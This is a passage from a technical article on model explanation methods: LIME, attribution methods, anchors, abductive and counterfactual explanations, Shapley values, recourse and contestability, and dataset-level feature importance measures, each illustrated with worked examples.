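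Each sign is correct for some inputs. With x₂ present, switching on x₁ raises the output from 2 to 3, but with x₂ absent it lowers the output from 2 to 0. A narrow neighbourhood consists mostly of inputs where x₂ is present, and a wide one gives more weight to inputs where it is absent. An analyst who notices the reversal can report the two effects, +1 and −2, which are more useful than either coefficient.

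Garreau and von Luxburg found a reversal of this kind in a nonlinear model trained on wine data. They recommend large widths, at which the coefficients stabilize, and consider the default satisfactory. However, a stable explanation is not necessarily local. At the default width, an input that differs from the explained one in every feature still has a weight of exp(−2/3) = 0.51, whatever the number of features. *Explaining the Explainer* warns that using a very wide neighbourhood amounts to fitting one simple model to all of f, which fails if f is complicated.

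They also state that all coefficients tend to 0 as the width shrinks, but their formula doesn't support this. In the example, the coefficient of x₁ tends to 1. Coefficients do vanish in their experiments, but this is because the weights become so small that the penalty on large coefficients outweighs the data.

A simple check is to compare the fitted formula with f at the explained input. In the example, the formula returns 2.48 at the default width and 2.96 at width 0.5, while f returns 3. *Explaining the Explainer* proves that such a gap generally remains even for linear models with unlimited samples. An analyst can report the gap along with the coefficients at several widths.

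LIME works differently on text and images, where it switches words or image patches on and off. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives a formula for the coefficients and again finds them linear in the model. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds that, for smooth models, a patch's coefficient resembles the sum of its pixels' Integrated Gradients, even though LIME samples altered images and Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slopes.

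### One kind of approximation, many neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) generalize this connection in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* by showing that eight attribution methods fit a linear function to f. The methods differ only in where they compare the two functions and whether they match outputs or slopes.

| Method | Where it compares the linear function with f | What it matches |
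|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | At the input plus random noise | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | At the input plus random noise | Slopes |
| Vanilla Gradients | At the input plus vanishingly small noise | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | Along the line from zero to the input | Slopes |
| Gradient × Input | On the same line, next to the input | Slopes |
| LIME (without bins) | With random sets of features set to zero, weighted by closeness | Outputs |
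| KernelSHAP | With random sets of features set to zero, weighted to give Shapley values | Outputs |
| Occlusion | With one feature at a time set to zero | Outputs |

This explains much of the disagreement between methods, since a curved function has different best linear fits in different places. Han and colleagues also prove a theorem they call "no free lunch". Let D be the smallest worst-case error that any linear function can achieve over all inputs. Then, however well an explanation fits f in one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least D.

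The function f = x² between 0 and 2 illustrates the proof. Every straight line misses this curve by at least 0.5 somewhere, so D = 0.5. The line 2x − 1 is almost perfect near x = 1, but it is off by 1 at x = 0, so it fits poorly in any neighbourhood that includes 0. The same argument applies to every line. The theorem is nearly obvious once stated, and it does not rank the eight methods. In practice, it means that anyone asking for the best explanation has to say which inputs it should cover.

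Their experiments show how much this matters when researchers compare methods, because the choice of test largely decided which methods did best. They explained 100 predictions of a neural network that estimates life expectancy from data on countries. They then altered the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the prediction moved, with less movement counting as better. LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best when the features were set to zero, while SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients did best when noise was added to them.

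Han and colleagues propose choosing a method by a criterion called model recovery, which requires the explanation to return f's own weights when f is itself linear. With continuous features, only the three methods that add noise to the input meet this criterion. The other five return each weight times the feature's value. For f = 2x₁ + x₂ at the input (3, 5), they give 6 and 5 instead of 2 and 1.

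The criterion suits a user who wants to know how f responds to small changes. Someone who wants each feature's share of the output, compared with an input of zeros, should prefer 6 and 5, which sum to the prediction of 11. Switching features off can miss a pattern entirely, which is a better argument against it. The function sin(x) is 0 at both x = π and x = 0, so a method that tries only these two values finds no effect. This problem doesn't arise for features that are naturally on or off, and for these Han and colleagues recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or Occlusion.

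### Anchors

An anchor gives up on imitating f and instead states a condition under which the decision usually stays the same. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, define the two numbers that describe such a rule:

- Coverage is the probability that a random input satisfies the rule.
- Precision is the probability that an input satisfying the rule gets the same decision as the explained input.

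Suppose a lender's program approves applicants who have a steady job and also have savings or a guarantor. Half of all applicants have each of the three, independently of the others. For an approved applicant who has all three, the rule "steady job" has coverage of 0.5 and precision of 0.75. Adding "savings" raises precision to 1 but halves coverage to 0.25.

Precision has to be estimated from samples, so Ribeiro and colleagues' guarantee is probabilistic. The user chooses a precision threshold, such as 0.95, and a small error probability δ. The method searches for rules whose precision reaches the threshold with probability at least 1 − δ, and selects the one with the most coverage. For a single rule chosen in advance, 59 random inputs with no exception are enough for a threshold of 0.95 and δ = 0.05, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just below 0.05. A search through many rules needs more samples, since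 testing more rules makes it more likely that one passes by chance.

The guarantee also depends on which inputs the method samples. If 90% of applicants had savings and 90% had a guarantor, the rule "steady job" would have a precision of 0.99 and pass easily. The program would still reject someone with a steady job but no savings and no guarantor.

Günther and colleagues prove that this gap can be serious. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions, on a random sample of other inputs, that was still possible given only the explained prediction. When f may be a decision tree of any depth, an anchor with a precision strictly between 0 and 1 is uninformative. Such a tree can put each sampled input in its own tiny region, give it any label, and adjust the rest of the space to reach the stated precision. An anchor becomes informative if its precision is exactly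 1, or if the user knows a limit on the tree's depth. A tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ final regions, so it can't give every input in a large enough sample its own region.

"Uninformative" is a strong word for this result, because a precision of 0.95 still means that a new applicant drawn at random from those who satisfy the rule has a 95% chance of the same decision. The definition counts only what the user can exclude with certainty, and by that standard most statistical evidence is uninformative. The standard is right for a particular applicant who asks whether the rule guarantees her the same decision, because a rule with precision below 1 does not.

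### Abductive explanations

An abductive explanation does make that promise. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, define it as a set of the explained input's feature values with two properties:

- Every input with these values gets the same decision, whatever its other features are.
- If we remove any value from the set, this is no longer true.

The approved applicant above has two abductive explanations, "job and savings" and "job and guarantor". Such sets are smallest only in the sense that none of their conditions can be dropped, so they can differ in size. If the program instead approved anyone with a steady job, or with both savings and a guarantor, this applicant's explanations would be "job" and "savings and guarantor".

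Because the definition covers every possible input, the guarantee doesn't depend on how common any input is. But establishing it can take a lot of computing time. With 30 yes-or-no features, a set of five values leaves 2²⁵ combinations of the others, or about 34 million. Someone who can only query the model has to try all of them, since any untested combination could be the exception. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui, 2024) cites a proof that even checking one candidate set is co-NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case. Faster methods exist for some kinds of model, such as decision trees, but they use the model's structure and so are not model-agnostic. The methods for neural networks have worked only on relatively small networks.

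### What explanations from a sample can guarantee

A cheaper option is to require the guarantee only for a sample of inputs. Checking a set of values then takes one pass through the sample. To find a set with nothing superfluous, the analyst can start with all the values and drop them one at a time, keeping each deletion that produces no counterexample in the sample. Amgoud and colleagues ask which properties such a method can have. Their most important axioms are:

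- Feasibility: an explanation consists of values from the explained input.
- Validity: no input in the sample has those values and a different decision.
- Success: every input in the sample gets at least one explanation.
- Irreducibility: removing any value from an explanation makes it invalid in the sample.
- Coherence: explanations for different decisions never fit the same possible input.
- Completeness: the method returns every valid explanation. (This has nothing to do with the axiom of the same name for attributions.)

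Feasibility, success, irreducibility and coherence provably conflict, and a sample of three inputs is enough to show it. Suppose a model with two features assigns (0, 1) to class A, (1, 0) to class B and (0, 0) to class C. The only irreducible explanation for the first input is "x₂ = 1", because x₁ = 0 also occurs in class C. For the second, it is "x₁ = 1". The input (1, 1), which is not in the sample, fits both explanations, so it would have to belong to both A and B. A complete method must return both explanations, so completeness also conflicts with feasibility and coherence.

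Irreducible explanations can also change as the sample grows. If the sample contains only (0, 0) in class A and (0, 1) in class B, the irreducible explanation for (0, 0) is "x₂ = 0". Adding (1, 0) in class B makes this invalid, and the only irreducible explanation becomes "x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0". Amgoud and colleagues therefore show that no irreducible method with feasibility, validity and success can guarantee that new data will never remove an explanation, or that it will never add one.

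Three families of methods keep feasibility, validity and success:

| What the method returns | What it adds | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Every valid set | Completeness | Coherence, irreducibility |
| Only valid sets with nothing superfluous | Irreducibility | Coherence, completeness |
| A selection of valid sets that never contradict one another | Coherence | Irreducibility, completeness |

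A method can have both coherence and irreducibility if it sometimes returns no explanation. Amgoud and colleagues prefer the third family, arguing that people have a right to an explanation and that explanations shouldn't contradict one another.

They test the options on data about 101 zoo animals with 16 features, assuming a classifier that assigns each animal to the correct class out of seven. The irreducible explanation for classifying an antelope as a mammal is that it gives milk, and the one for classifying a crow as a bird is that it has feathers. These explanations are incoherent because an animal could in principle both give milk and have feathers. One coherent method keeps only explanations that contradict no other valid explanation, but for the antelope it produces an unhelpful list of 14 features, including that the animal isn't venomous and has four legs.

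Another coherent method first fits a decision tree that agrees with the classifier on the whole sample, then finds explanations that hold for every possible input to the tree. The explanations are now that the antelope is a mammal because it gives milk, and that the crow is a bird because it has feathers and doesn't give milk. They are short and consistent, but guaranteed only for the tree, which may disagree with the classifier on any animal outside the sample.

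Coherent explanations can still be false. Suppose the real model returns 1 when exactly one of two features is 1, and the sample contains only (0, 0) and (0, 1). The explanations "0 because x₂ = 0" and "1 because x₂ = 1" are valid in the sample and never contradict each other, but the first is wrong for (1, 0) and the second for (1, 1). A user who needs certainty has to search the whole feature space, while one who can accept exceptions is better off with an anchor, which estimates how common those exceptions are.

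### Shapley values and logical relevance

Abductive explanations also give a standard for judging feature importance. Marques-Silva and Huang call a feature relevant to a prediction if it appears in at least one abductive explanation of that prediction, and irrelevant otherwise. They argue that Shapley values violate this standard so badly that using them for explanation is "fundamentally flawed".

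Their main example has four binary features. The model returns 1 if x₁ = 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1, and 0 otherwise. At the input (0, 0, 0, 0) it returns 0. The only abductive explanation is x₂ = x₃ = x₄ = 0, since these values guarantee an output of 0 whatever x₁ is. x₁ is irrelevant because it does not appear in this explanation.

For the Shapley values, v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep their explained values and all combinations of the others are equally likely. Three of the 16 possible inputs give 1, all with x₁ = 0, so fixing x₁ = 0 raises the average from 3/16 to 3/8. If one or two of the other features are already fixed, fixing x₁ adds 1/4, and if all three are fixed, it adds nothing. The weighted average of these contributions is 11/64, or about 0.172. Each of the other features gets about −0.120, so the irrelevant feature, x₁,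 ranks first by absolute value.

Marques-Silva and Huang then checked every nonconstant function of four binary features at every input. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute Shapley value than a relevant one for at least one input. Each function has 16 inputs, though, and the problem occurred in only about 10% of all function-input pairs. An irrelevant feature ranked first, as in the example, in about 0.2% of pairs. Because these percentages weight every possible function equally, they don't estimate how often the problem occurs in models that people use.

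The example doesn't violate the dummy axiom, because the model does use x₁. At (0, 0, 0, 1), changing x₁ from 0 to 1 changes the output from 1 to 0. Logical irrelevance concerns a single prediction and means that x₁ isn't needed to guarantee it. If x₁ recorded an applicant's sex, an auditor would be wrong to conclude that the model ignores sex because x₁ is absent from the explanation.

The ranking also depends on the value function. Marques-Silva and Huang chose one that measures average output and then judged the result by whether features guarantee the decision. We can instead set v(S) = 1 if the values in S guarantee the decision and v(S) = 0 if they don't. In the example, only coalitions that contain x₂, x₃ and x₄ are then worth 1:

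| Feature | Relevant? | Shapley value, average output | Shapley value, guaranteed decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | No | 0.172 | 0 |
| x₂, x₃ and x₄ (each) | Yes | −0.120 | 0.333 |

This works for every classifier. If S guarantees the decision once feature i is added, then S and i together contain an abductive explanation. If i is irrelevant, that explanation doesn't include i, so S already guaranteed the decision. An irrelevant feature therefore never changes v and gets a value of 0. A relevant feature turns at least one coalition from insufficient to sufficient, and no feature does the reverse, so its value is positive and it ranks above every irrelevant feature.

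Marques-Silva and Huang come close to this answer when they suggest that Shapley values go wrong because they count coalitions that should be excluded. They mention an alternative score from their earlier work, but say that its relation to Shapley values is unclear. The argument above shows that the Shapley formula can be consistent with logical relevance with its axioms unchanged. The objection therefore applies to a particular value function, though a widely used one.

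The corrected scores are at least as hard to compute as abductive explanations, because they require checking whether each coalition guarantees the decision. They also ignore coalitions that make the decision likely without guaranteeing it. In the lender example, they give 2/3 to the steady job and 1/6 each to savings and the guarantor, even if 99% of applicants have savings and the guarantor rarely matters. If the decision depends on whether an odd number of features equal 1, only the full set of values guarantees it, so every feature gets the same score.

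## Choosing a counterfactual explanation

A rejected loan applicant may want to know what would have led to a different decision. A lender could answer by naming a fact that counted against the applicant ("if you had not been self-employed") or one that was missing ("if your income had been $35,000"). Either answer could be about this applicant or about all applicants. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) uses axioms to distinguish these kinds of answer and proves that no method can have every desirable property.

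In their running example, a program decides where to take a friend, given the temperature and the friend's favourite activity:

| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | beach | beach | beach |
| Mild | mountain | cinema | cinema |
| Freezing | cinema | cinema | mountain |

### Nine axioms

An input x is a set of values, such as {hot, climbing}, and f(x) is its class. Each feature has finitely many possible values. A method returns a set L(x) of explanations, and each explanation E is a set of values. The input x[E] is the result of replacing x's values for the same features with those in E, and x \ y is the set of values in x that are not in y. The core of a class is the set of values that all its inputs share. For example, the core of "beach" is {hot}.

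| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Every input gets an explanation | L(x) ≠ ∅ |
| Non-triviality | No explanation is empty | ∅ ∉ L(x) |
| Equivalence | Inputs in the same class get the same explanations | If f(x) = f(x′), then L(x) = L(x′) |
| Feasibility | E contains only values that x has | E ⊆ x |
| Coreness | E contains only values that the whole class shares | E ⊆ Core(f(x)) |
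| Sceptical validity | Replacing exactly the values in E changes the class, whatever the new values are | f(y) ≠ f(x) for every y with x \ y = E |
| Novelty | E contains only values that x lacks | E ∩ x = ∅ |
| Strong validity | No input with the values in E belongs to the explained class | f(y) ≠ f(x) for every y ⊇ E |
| Weak validity | Putting E into x changes the class | f(x[E]) ≠ f(x) |

The last six apply to every E in L(x). "Feasibility" is a misleading name because it has nothing to do with whether anyone could make the change.

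### Seven conflicts

No method can combine success with any of the following:

- non-triviality and coreness
- feasibility and sceptical validity
- novelty and strong validity
- non-triviality, feasibility and novelty
- feasibility and weak validity
- non-triviality, equivalence and feasibility
- non-triviality, equivalence and novelty

The Success axiom appears in every conflict because a method that never returns an explanation cannot violate the other eight axioms.

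The class "mountain" proves the first conflict. Its two inputs, {mild, climbing} and {freezing, skiing}, share no value, so its core is empty. Under coreness, the only possible explanation is then the empty one, which non-triviality rules out. The method therefore cannot return any explanation, which violates success.

For the second conflict, take {freezing, reading}, which leads to the cinema. Feasibility allows four explanations, and sceptical validity rules out each of them:

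- The empty set changes nothing.
- {freezing} fails because a mild day with reading also leads to the cinema.
- {reading} fails because a freezing day with climbing does too.
- {freezing, reading} fails because so does a mild day with skiing.

The third conflict matters more in practice. Suppose a lender approves only applicants who have both a steady job and savings, and rejects someone who has the job but no savings. Only {job, savings} guarantees approval for everyone who has those values. But this applicant already has a job, so including the job would violate novelty.

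### Five types of explanation

For each of five types of explanation, Amgoud and Cooper show that a method satisfies the axioms in brackets if and only if everything it returns is of that type.

- A global necessary reason (coreness and non-triviality) answers "What do all inputs in this class have in common?"
- A local necessary reason (feasibility and sceptical validity) answers "Which of this input's values could not be replaced without changing the class, if the rest stayed the same?"
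- A global sufficient reason (strong validity) answers "Which values keep every input that has them out of this class?"
- A sceptical sufficient reason (novelty and strong validity) is local and answers "Which new values would take this input out of its class, whatever its other values were?"
- A credulous sufficient reason (novelty and weak validity) is also local and answers "Which new values would change this input's class if the rest stayed the same?"

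The table gives the reasons for three inputs, leaving out any that contain a shorter reason of the same type.

| Type | Hot, climbing (beach) | Mild, climbing (mountain) | Freezing, reading (cinema) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | hot | none | none |
| Local necessary | hot | mild; climbing | none |
| Global sufficient | mild; freezing | hot; reading; mild + skiing; freezing + climbing | hot; mild + climbing; freezing + skiing |
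| Sceptical sufficient | mild; freezing | hot; reading | hot; mild + climbing |
| Credulous sufficient | mild; freezing | hot; freezing; reading; skiing | hot; skiing; mild + climbing |

On the hot day, "hot" is a global necessary reason because friends go to the beach only on hot days. It is also a local one because a friend who likes climbing would go to the mountain on a mild day and to the cinema on a freezing one. "Climbing" is neither, because a friend who likes any other activity would still go to the beach on a hot day.

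The last column shows how the sceptical and credulous types differ. If the friend liked skiing instead of reading, the freezing day would lead to the mountain, so "skiing" is a credulous reason. It isn't a sceptical one, because liking skiing leads to the cinema when the day is mild.

"Necessary" is a strong word for the local type. In the middle column, replacing either "mild" or "climbing" alone always changes the class, but replacing both can leave it unchanged, since {freezing, skiing} also leads to the mountain.

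Amgoud and Cooper think that necessary reasons suit people better when they exist, because "if it had not been hot" covers every alternative temperature in a few words. This works for features with a few values, but rarely for numeric features. If a lender rejects Alice, who earns $20,000, her income is a local necessary reason only if she would have got the loan with any other income, including $19,000. The useful answer, "if you had earned $35,000", is a sufficient reason.

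The terms also vary between papers. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) defines a global sufficient reason as a set of features that determines the prediction for every input. In the example, that would be temperature and activity together, since neither alone is always enough.

### What counts as the closest change

Nearly all existing methods return credulous sufficient reasons. They look for the closest input in another class and report the values that differ. Amgoud and Cooper prove that a method satisfies success, novelty and weak validity if and only if it picks the top explanations from a ranking that places all class-changing sets of new values above everything else. The axioms don't constrain the ranking further, so they don't determine what "closest" means.

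How distance is measured can decide which advice someone gets. Suppose a lender adds an applicant's income in thousands of dollars to five times their years in the current job, and approves applicants who score at least 40. An applicant with an income of $20,000 and two years in the job scores 30. Either earning $10,000 more or staying two more years would be enough. If distance is the total change in thousands of dollars and years, staying longer is the closer option, at 2 compared with 10. If the lender records job length in months, staying longer is 24 away, so earning more is closer. Counting the changed features gives a tie, because each option changes one.

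*PAR* (2026) lists four common criteria for a good counterfactual. Proximity means a small distance, and sparsity means few changed features. Actionability requires that features a person can't change stay fixed. Plausibility requires the new input to resemble real cases that got the desired decision. Amgoud and Cooper also mention diversity, which favours offering several different options. In the lending example, the simplest solution would be to show the applicant both options.

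Requiring counterfactuals to be actionable can rule out all of them. Nobody can change the weather, and on a hot day every activity leads to the beach, so a method that can change only the activity finds no counterfactual. A later section covers another conflict, between useful recourse and explanations that vary continuously with the input.

### The cost of finding and checking

Amgoud and Cooper analyse how hard it is to find such explanations, or to check a supplied one, when the features are yes-or-no and the model is a known logical formula. "Linear" means that the work grows in proportion to the number of features. "NP-hard" and "co-NP-complete" both mean that no known algorithm is fast in every case.

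| Type | Checking a given explanation | Finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | co-NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Local necessary | linear | NP-hard |
| Global sufficient | co-NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Sceptical sufficient | co-NP-complete | linear |
| Credulous sufficient | linear | NP-hard |
| Closest credulous sufficient | co-NP-complete | NP-hard |

If features can have more than two values, checking a local necessary reason becomes co-NP-complete and finding a sceptical sufficient one becomes NP-hard.

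The easy search in the fourth row reverses every feature of the input and runs the model once. If the class changes, the full set of reversed values is a sceptical reason. If it doesn't, no sceptical reason exists. The result is of limited use because few applicants want an explanation that involves changing every feature.

Finding a credulous reason is hard only in the worst case, when inputs in another class are rare and well hidden. A lender's records normally contain approved applicants, and the differences between any one of them and the rejected applicant form a credulous reason. Proving that no closer counterfactual exists is harder. With 30 yes-or-no features and a counterfactual that changes three of them, an analyst can rule out any smaller change with 465 queries (30 single changes and 435 pairs). If the counterfactual changes ten features, the same check takes about 23 million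 queries.

### Guarantees that cover more than one input

A credulous reason relies on everything else staying the same. If an applicant spends a year building up savings but loses a guarantor in the meantime, the promised approval may no longer hold. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, propose an explanation that lists the features to change, their new values, and the features that must stay as they are. The remaining features are free, meaning they can take any value without affecting the new decision.

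Their example is a function that we can read as another lender's rule: approve anyone who has a steady job and savings, or who has a guarantor. For an applicant with only a steady job, one formal counterfactual is "get savings and keep your job", which works with or without a guarantor. Another is "find a guarantor", which works whatever happens to the job and savings. Listing the values to keep separately from the values to change also avoids the conflict between success, novelty and strong validity. The values to change are all new, and together with the values to keep they guarantee the new decision.

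The method relies on a solver, a program that can prove statements about all possible inputs. It takes two steps:

1. Take the features one at a time and ask whether a different decision is still possible with this feature held at its original value. If so, hold it there. The features that the method could not hold are the ones to change, and the solver's example supplies their new values.
2. Take the unchanged features one at a time and ask whether the new decision would survive any value of this feature. If so, set it free. The rest must stay as they are.

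After step 2, the changed and kept features together form an abductive explanation of the new decision. Step 2 can skip the changed features because step 1 would have left any of them at its original value if the new decision didn't depend on it. The result contains no unnecessary change, but processing the features in a different order may give a shorter list.

Ignatiev and colleagues tested the method on 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets, using tree ensembles and small neural networks. It always finished, with a median time of 0.5 seconds for the trees and 0.08 seconds for the networks, and at least half of the explanations changed just one feature. They also compared it with DiCE, a popular method that returns single inputs. The formal counterfactual changed as few features as DiCE's, or fewer, in 87% of cases for the trees and 80% for the networks, so applicants usually don't have to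 change more features to get the stronger guarantee.

Some guarantees cover much more than others. For the trees, 58% of the features were free on average, or 49% counting only the features the trees used. For the networks, only 17% were free, and 22% of the guarantees covered only a single input. When Ignatiev and colleagues chose new values farther from the decision boundary, the share of free features rose to 22% and the share of single-input guarantees fell to 12%.

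Like the faster methods for abductive explanations, this one isn't model-agnostic, and the largest network had only 1,121 parameters. The guarantee also fixes the changed and kept features at exact values. Trees treat all values between two thresholds alike, so features can vary within those ranges, but for a neural network the proof doesn't cover an applicant whose savings differ slightly from the stated figure. An analyst who can only query the model can check its decision on the new input with one query, then sample the other features to estimate how often that decision holds, as anchors do.

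### Contesting a decision

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes recourse, which aims at a better future decision, from contesting, which aims to overturn a past one. Both can use credulous sufficient reasons, but recourse needs reasons about features that the person can change, while contesting usually needs reasons about features, such as race, that the person can't change and that the decision should not depend on.

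For someone contesting a decision, the closest counterfactual is therefore often the wrong one. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, an employer's program would have accepted Kenji if he had one more year of experience, which is the closest counterfactual. It would also have accepted him if he were white. They argue that he may rely on the second counterfactual even though it isn't the closest. This seems right, since any way of comparing the size of a change in race with a change in experience is arbitrary.

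Testing one feature at a time can miss discrimination. A program might reject a woman of colour who would still be rejected as a white woman or as a man of colour, but would be accepted as a white man. With five yes-or-no features that the decision should not depend on, there are 31 combinations to test. Even if none of them changes the outcome, the program may still discriminate through a proxy such as a postcode. If one does change the outcome, that warrants review but doesn't yet prove unfairness, because a model can use group membership to remove an unfair advantage, as in the earlier hiring example.

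The institution that made the decision also has an interest in choosing a harmless explanation. Huang and Grote propose letting people test their own hypothetical cases on the model with help from a case worker, and limiting the number of queries to protect privacy. They accept that counterfactuals are a poor way to find some errors. If a bank has recorded an applicant's debts wrongly, it should simply show her the record.

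The Court of Justice of the European Union took a similar view in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), where a mobile operator had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. It held that the main purpose of an explanation in such cases is to let people express their view and contest the decision, and that a complex formula is not enough. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. It didn't specify which data to vary, and Kenji's case shows how much that choice matters.

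### Auditing the whole model

An auditor should start with global reasons, because each one covers every input. If "over 70" is a global sufficient reason against approval, the lender never approves anyone over 70. If "citizen" is a global necessary reason for approval, the lender approves only citizens. Querying the model can rarely prove either statement, but a single exception disproves it. The auditor can list the values that all approved applicants in the data share, change each one in turn, and see whether the model still approves anyone.

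Global reasons are worse at revealing unequal thresholds. Suppose a lender approves men who earn at least $30,000 and women who earn at least $40,000. It approves some people of each sex and rejects others, so sex on its own is not a global reason for either decision. But for a woman who earns $35,000, "man" is a credulous sufficient reason. The auditor therefore also needs local counterfactuals for many people, and should compare the requirements for each group.

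*Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning* (2026) uses a small decision tree to sort people into groups and recommend a change for each group. The method balances how often the changes work against how hard they are to make, and it recovered a known gender bias in the Adult dataset. Making a model's decisions fairer doesn't necessarily close gaps in recourse. In credit scoring, *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) found that resampling the training data near the decision boundary aligned fairness in outcomes with fairness in recourse, while reweighting the training loss widened the recourse gap.

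## Choosing a measure of a feature's importance across a dataset

Attributions and counterfactuals explain one prediction at a time. Someone who wants to understand a whole model, or the data behind it, usually looks for one importance score per feature, but the common measures can rank features differently. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) imagine a data scientist studying what drives bicycle rentals. Her random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) explains 90% of the variation in rentals on unseen days. Two popular measures put temperature and season among the six most important features, but in a different order. She doesn't know which order to believe, or what she can conclude about rentals from either one.

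### Five measures and their formulas

The loss L(Y, f(X)) measures how far the prediction f(X) is from the outcome Y, for example by squared error. E denotes an expected value, which an analyst estimates by averaging over test data, as in the definitions in *Semi-knockoffs* (2026).

- Permutation importance: E[L(Y, f(X̃ⱼ, X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]. The replacement value X̃ⱼ comes from feature j's overall distribution, regardless of the other features and the outcome. Shuffling the feature's column does this.
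- Conditional permutation importance: the same formula, but X̃ⱼ comes from the values that feature j takes when the other features have their present values.
- LOCO ("leave one covariate out"): E[L(Y, f₋ⱼ(X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(X))], where f₋ⱼ is a new model trained without feature j.
- SAGE (Shapley additive global importance): the Shapley values of the game v(S) = E[L(Y, f_∅)] − E[L(Y, f_S(X_S))]. Here f_S(x_S) = E[f(X) ∣ X_S = x_S], and f_∅ is the average prediction. An interventional version of f_S also exists.
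- Partial dependence plot: the curve PDⱼ(x) = E[f(x, X₋ⱼ)], which gives the average prediction when every case has the value x for feature j.

The first four compare errors, so they need the true outcomes. The plot uses only the model's outputs.

### One feature, four scores

Suppose y = x₁ + x₂ + noise, where x₁ and x₂ are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The best model under squared error is f = x₁ + x₂, and its expected error is the variance of the noise. Each measure of x₁'s importance is the increase in expected error above that level.

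Shuffling x₁ changes the prediction by x₁ − x̃₁. The two values are independent and each has variance 1, so the squared error rises by 2, regardless of how strongly x₁ is correlated with x₂.

The feature x₁ equals 0.9x₂ plus a remainder with variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. In the conditional version, the replacement for x₁ has the same 0.9x₂ term but its own independent remainder, so the difference between x₁ and its replacement has variance 2 × 0.19 = 0.38.

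When LOCO removes x₁, the best prediction from x₂ alone is 0.9x₂ + x₂ = 1.9x₂. This leaves out only the part of x₁ that can't be predicted from x₂, so the error rises by 0.19.

For SAGE, either feature alone reduces the error by 1.9² = 3.61, and both together reduce it by 3.8, the variance of x₁ + x₂. So x₁ contributes 3.61 if it is added first and 0.19 if it is added second, an average of 1.9.

| Measure | Score of x₁ | Question it answers |
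|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 2 | How much worse would this model do if someone scrambled x₁? |
| Conditional permutation importance | 0.38 | How much worse would it do with a random x₁ that is realistic given x₂? |
| LOCO | 0.19 | How much accuracy would we lose if we stopped collecting x₁ and retrained? |
| SAGE | 1.9 | What is x₁'s share of the 3.8 units that the model explains? |

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, derive the first three results for linear models in general. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2025), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, show that LOCO is half of the conditional score for any model that is optimal under squared error. This is because conditional permutation compares two independent draws of a random quantity, while LOCO compares one draw with the average, and the variance is half the average squared difference between two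 draws. Du and colleagues include the factor of ½ in their definition of conditional importance, so anyone comparing scores from different programs should check which definition each uses.

For linear regression, *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) relates permutation scores to the coefficients and LOCO scores to the t-statistics. A t-statistic is a coefficient divided by its standard error, which increases when features are correlated.

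With a correlation of 0.99, x₁ would still score 2 by permutation, but only 0.04 by conditional permutation and 0.02 by LOCO. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) warns that conditional permutation can substantially underestimate importance when features are highly correlated. Whether these low scores are underestimates depends on the purpose. Du and colleagues consider LOCO and conditional permutation well suited to choosing which features to keep, because a near-copy is redundant, but poorly suited to describing which features carry the signal. They propose a measure that credits every feature that carries the signal. When x₁ and x₂ are exact copies, their measure gives each one 4, which is all of the explained variance, so the scores can add up to more than the total.

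At a correlation of 0.99, x₂ also has a LOCO score of 0.02, but dropping both features raises the error by 3.98, so the low scores do not mean that the features can both be dropped. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing correlated features together and retraining, which they call the most reliable check they know for this problem.

### What a score proves about the data

In their guide, Ewald and colleagues work out when a score shows that a feature is associated with the outcome. Some of their results require cross-entropy, a loss for models that output probabilities. This loss is lowest on average when the model gives the true probabilities. In the table, "optimal" means that no model has a lower expected loss.

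| Measure | What a nonzero score proves | What a zero proves, for an optimal model under cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | The feature is associated with Y, if it is independent of the other features given Y | It is independent of Y, if it is independent of the other features both overall and given Y |
| Conditional permutation importance | It adds information to the other features, whatever the model | It adds none |
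| LOCO | It adds information to the other features, if both models are optimal under squared error or cross-entropy | It adds none, if the retrained model is optimal too |
| SAGE | It adds information to at least one set of other features (possibly the empty set), if the model is optimal under squared error or cross-entropy | It adds none to any set |

Under squared error, a feature that affects only the spread of Y can get a score of zero from every measure in the table, so a zero is weaker evidence that Y does not depend on the feature.

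Of these measures, permutation importance proves the least about the data when it is nonzero. Suppose x₁ and Y are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, x₂ is a copy of x₁, and the model is f = x₁ − x₂. Before shuffling, the model always returns 0, which is the best possible prediction. After x₁ is shuffled, it no longer cancels x₂, and the squared error rises from 1 to 3. The importance is therefore 2, as in the worked example, even though x₁ is independent of the outcome here.

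Requiring the features to be independent doesn't solve this. In the two-coin example, where Y is 1 when exactly one coin lands heads, shuffling one coin makes a perfect model wrong half the time, even though neither coin alone is associated with Y.

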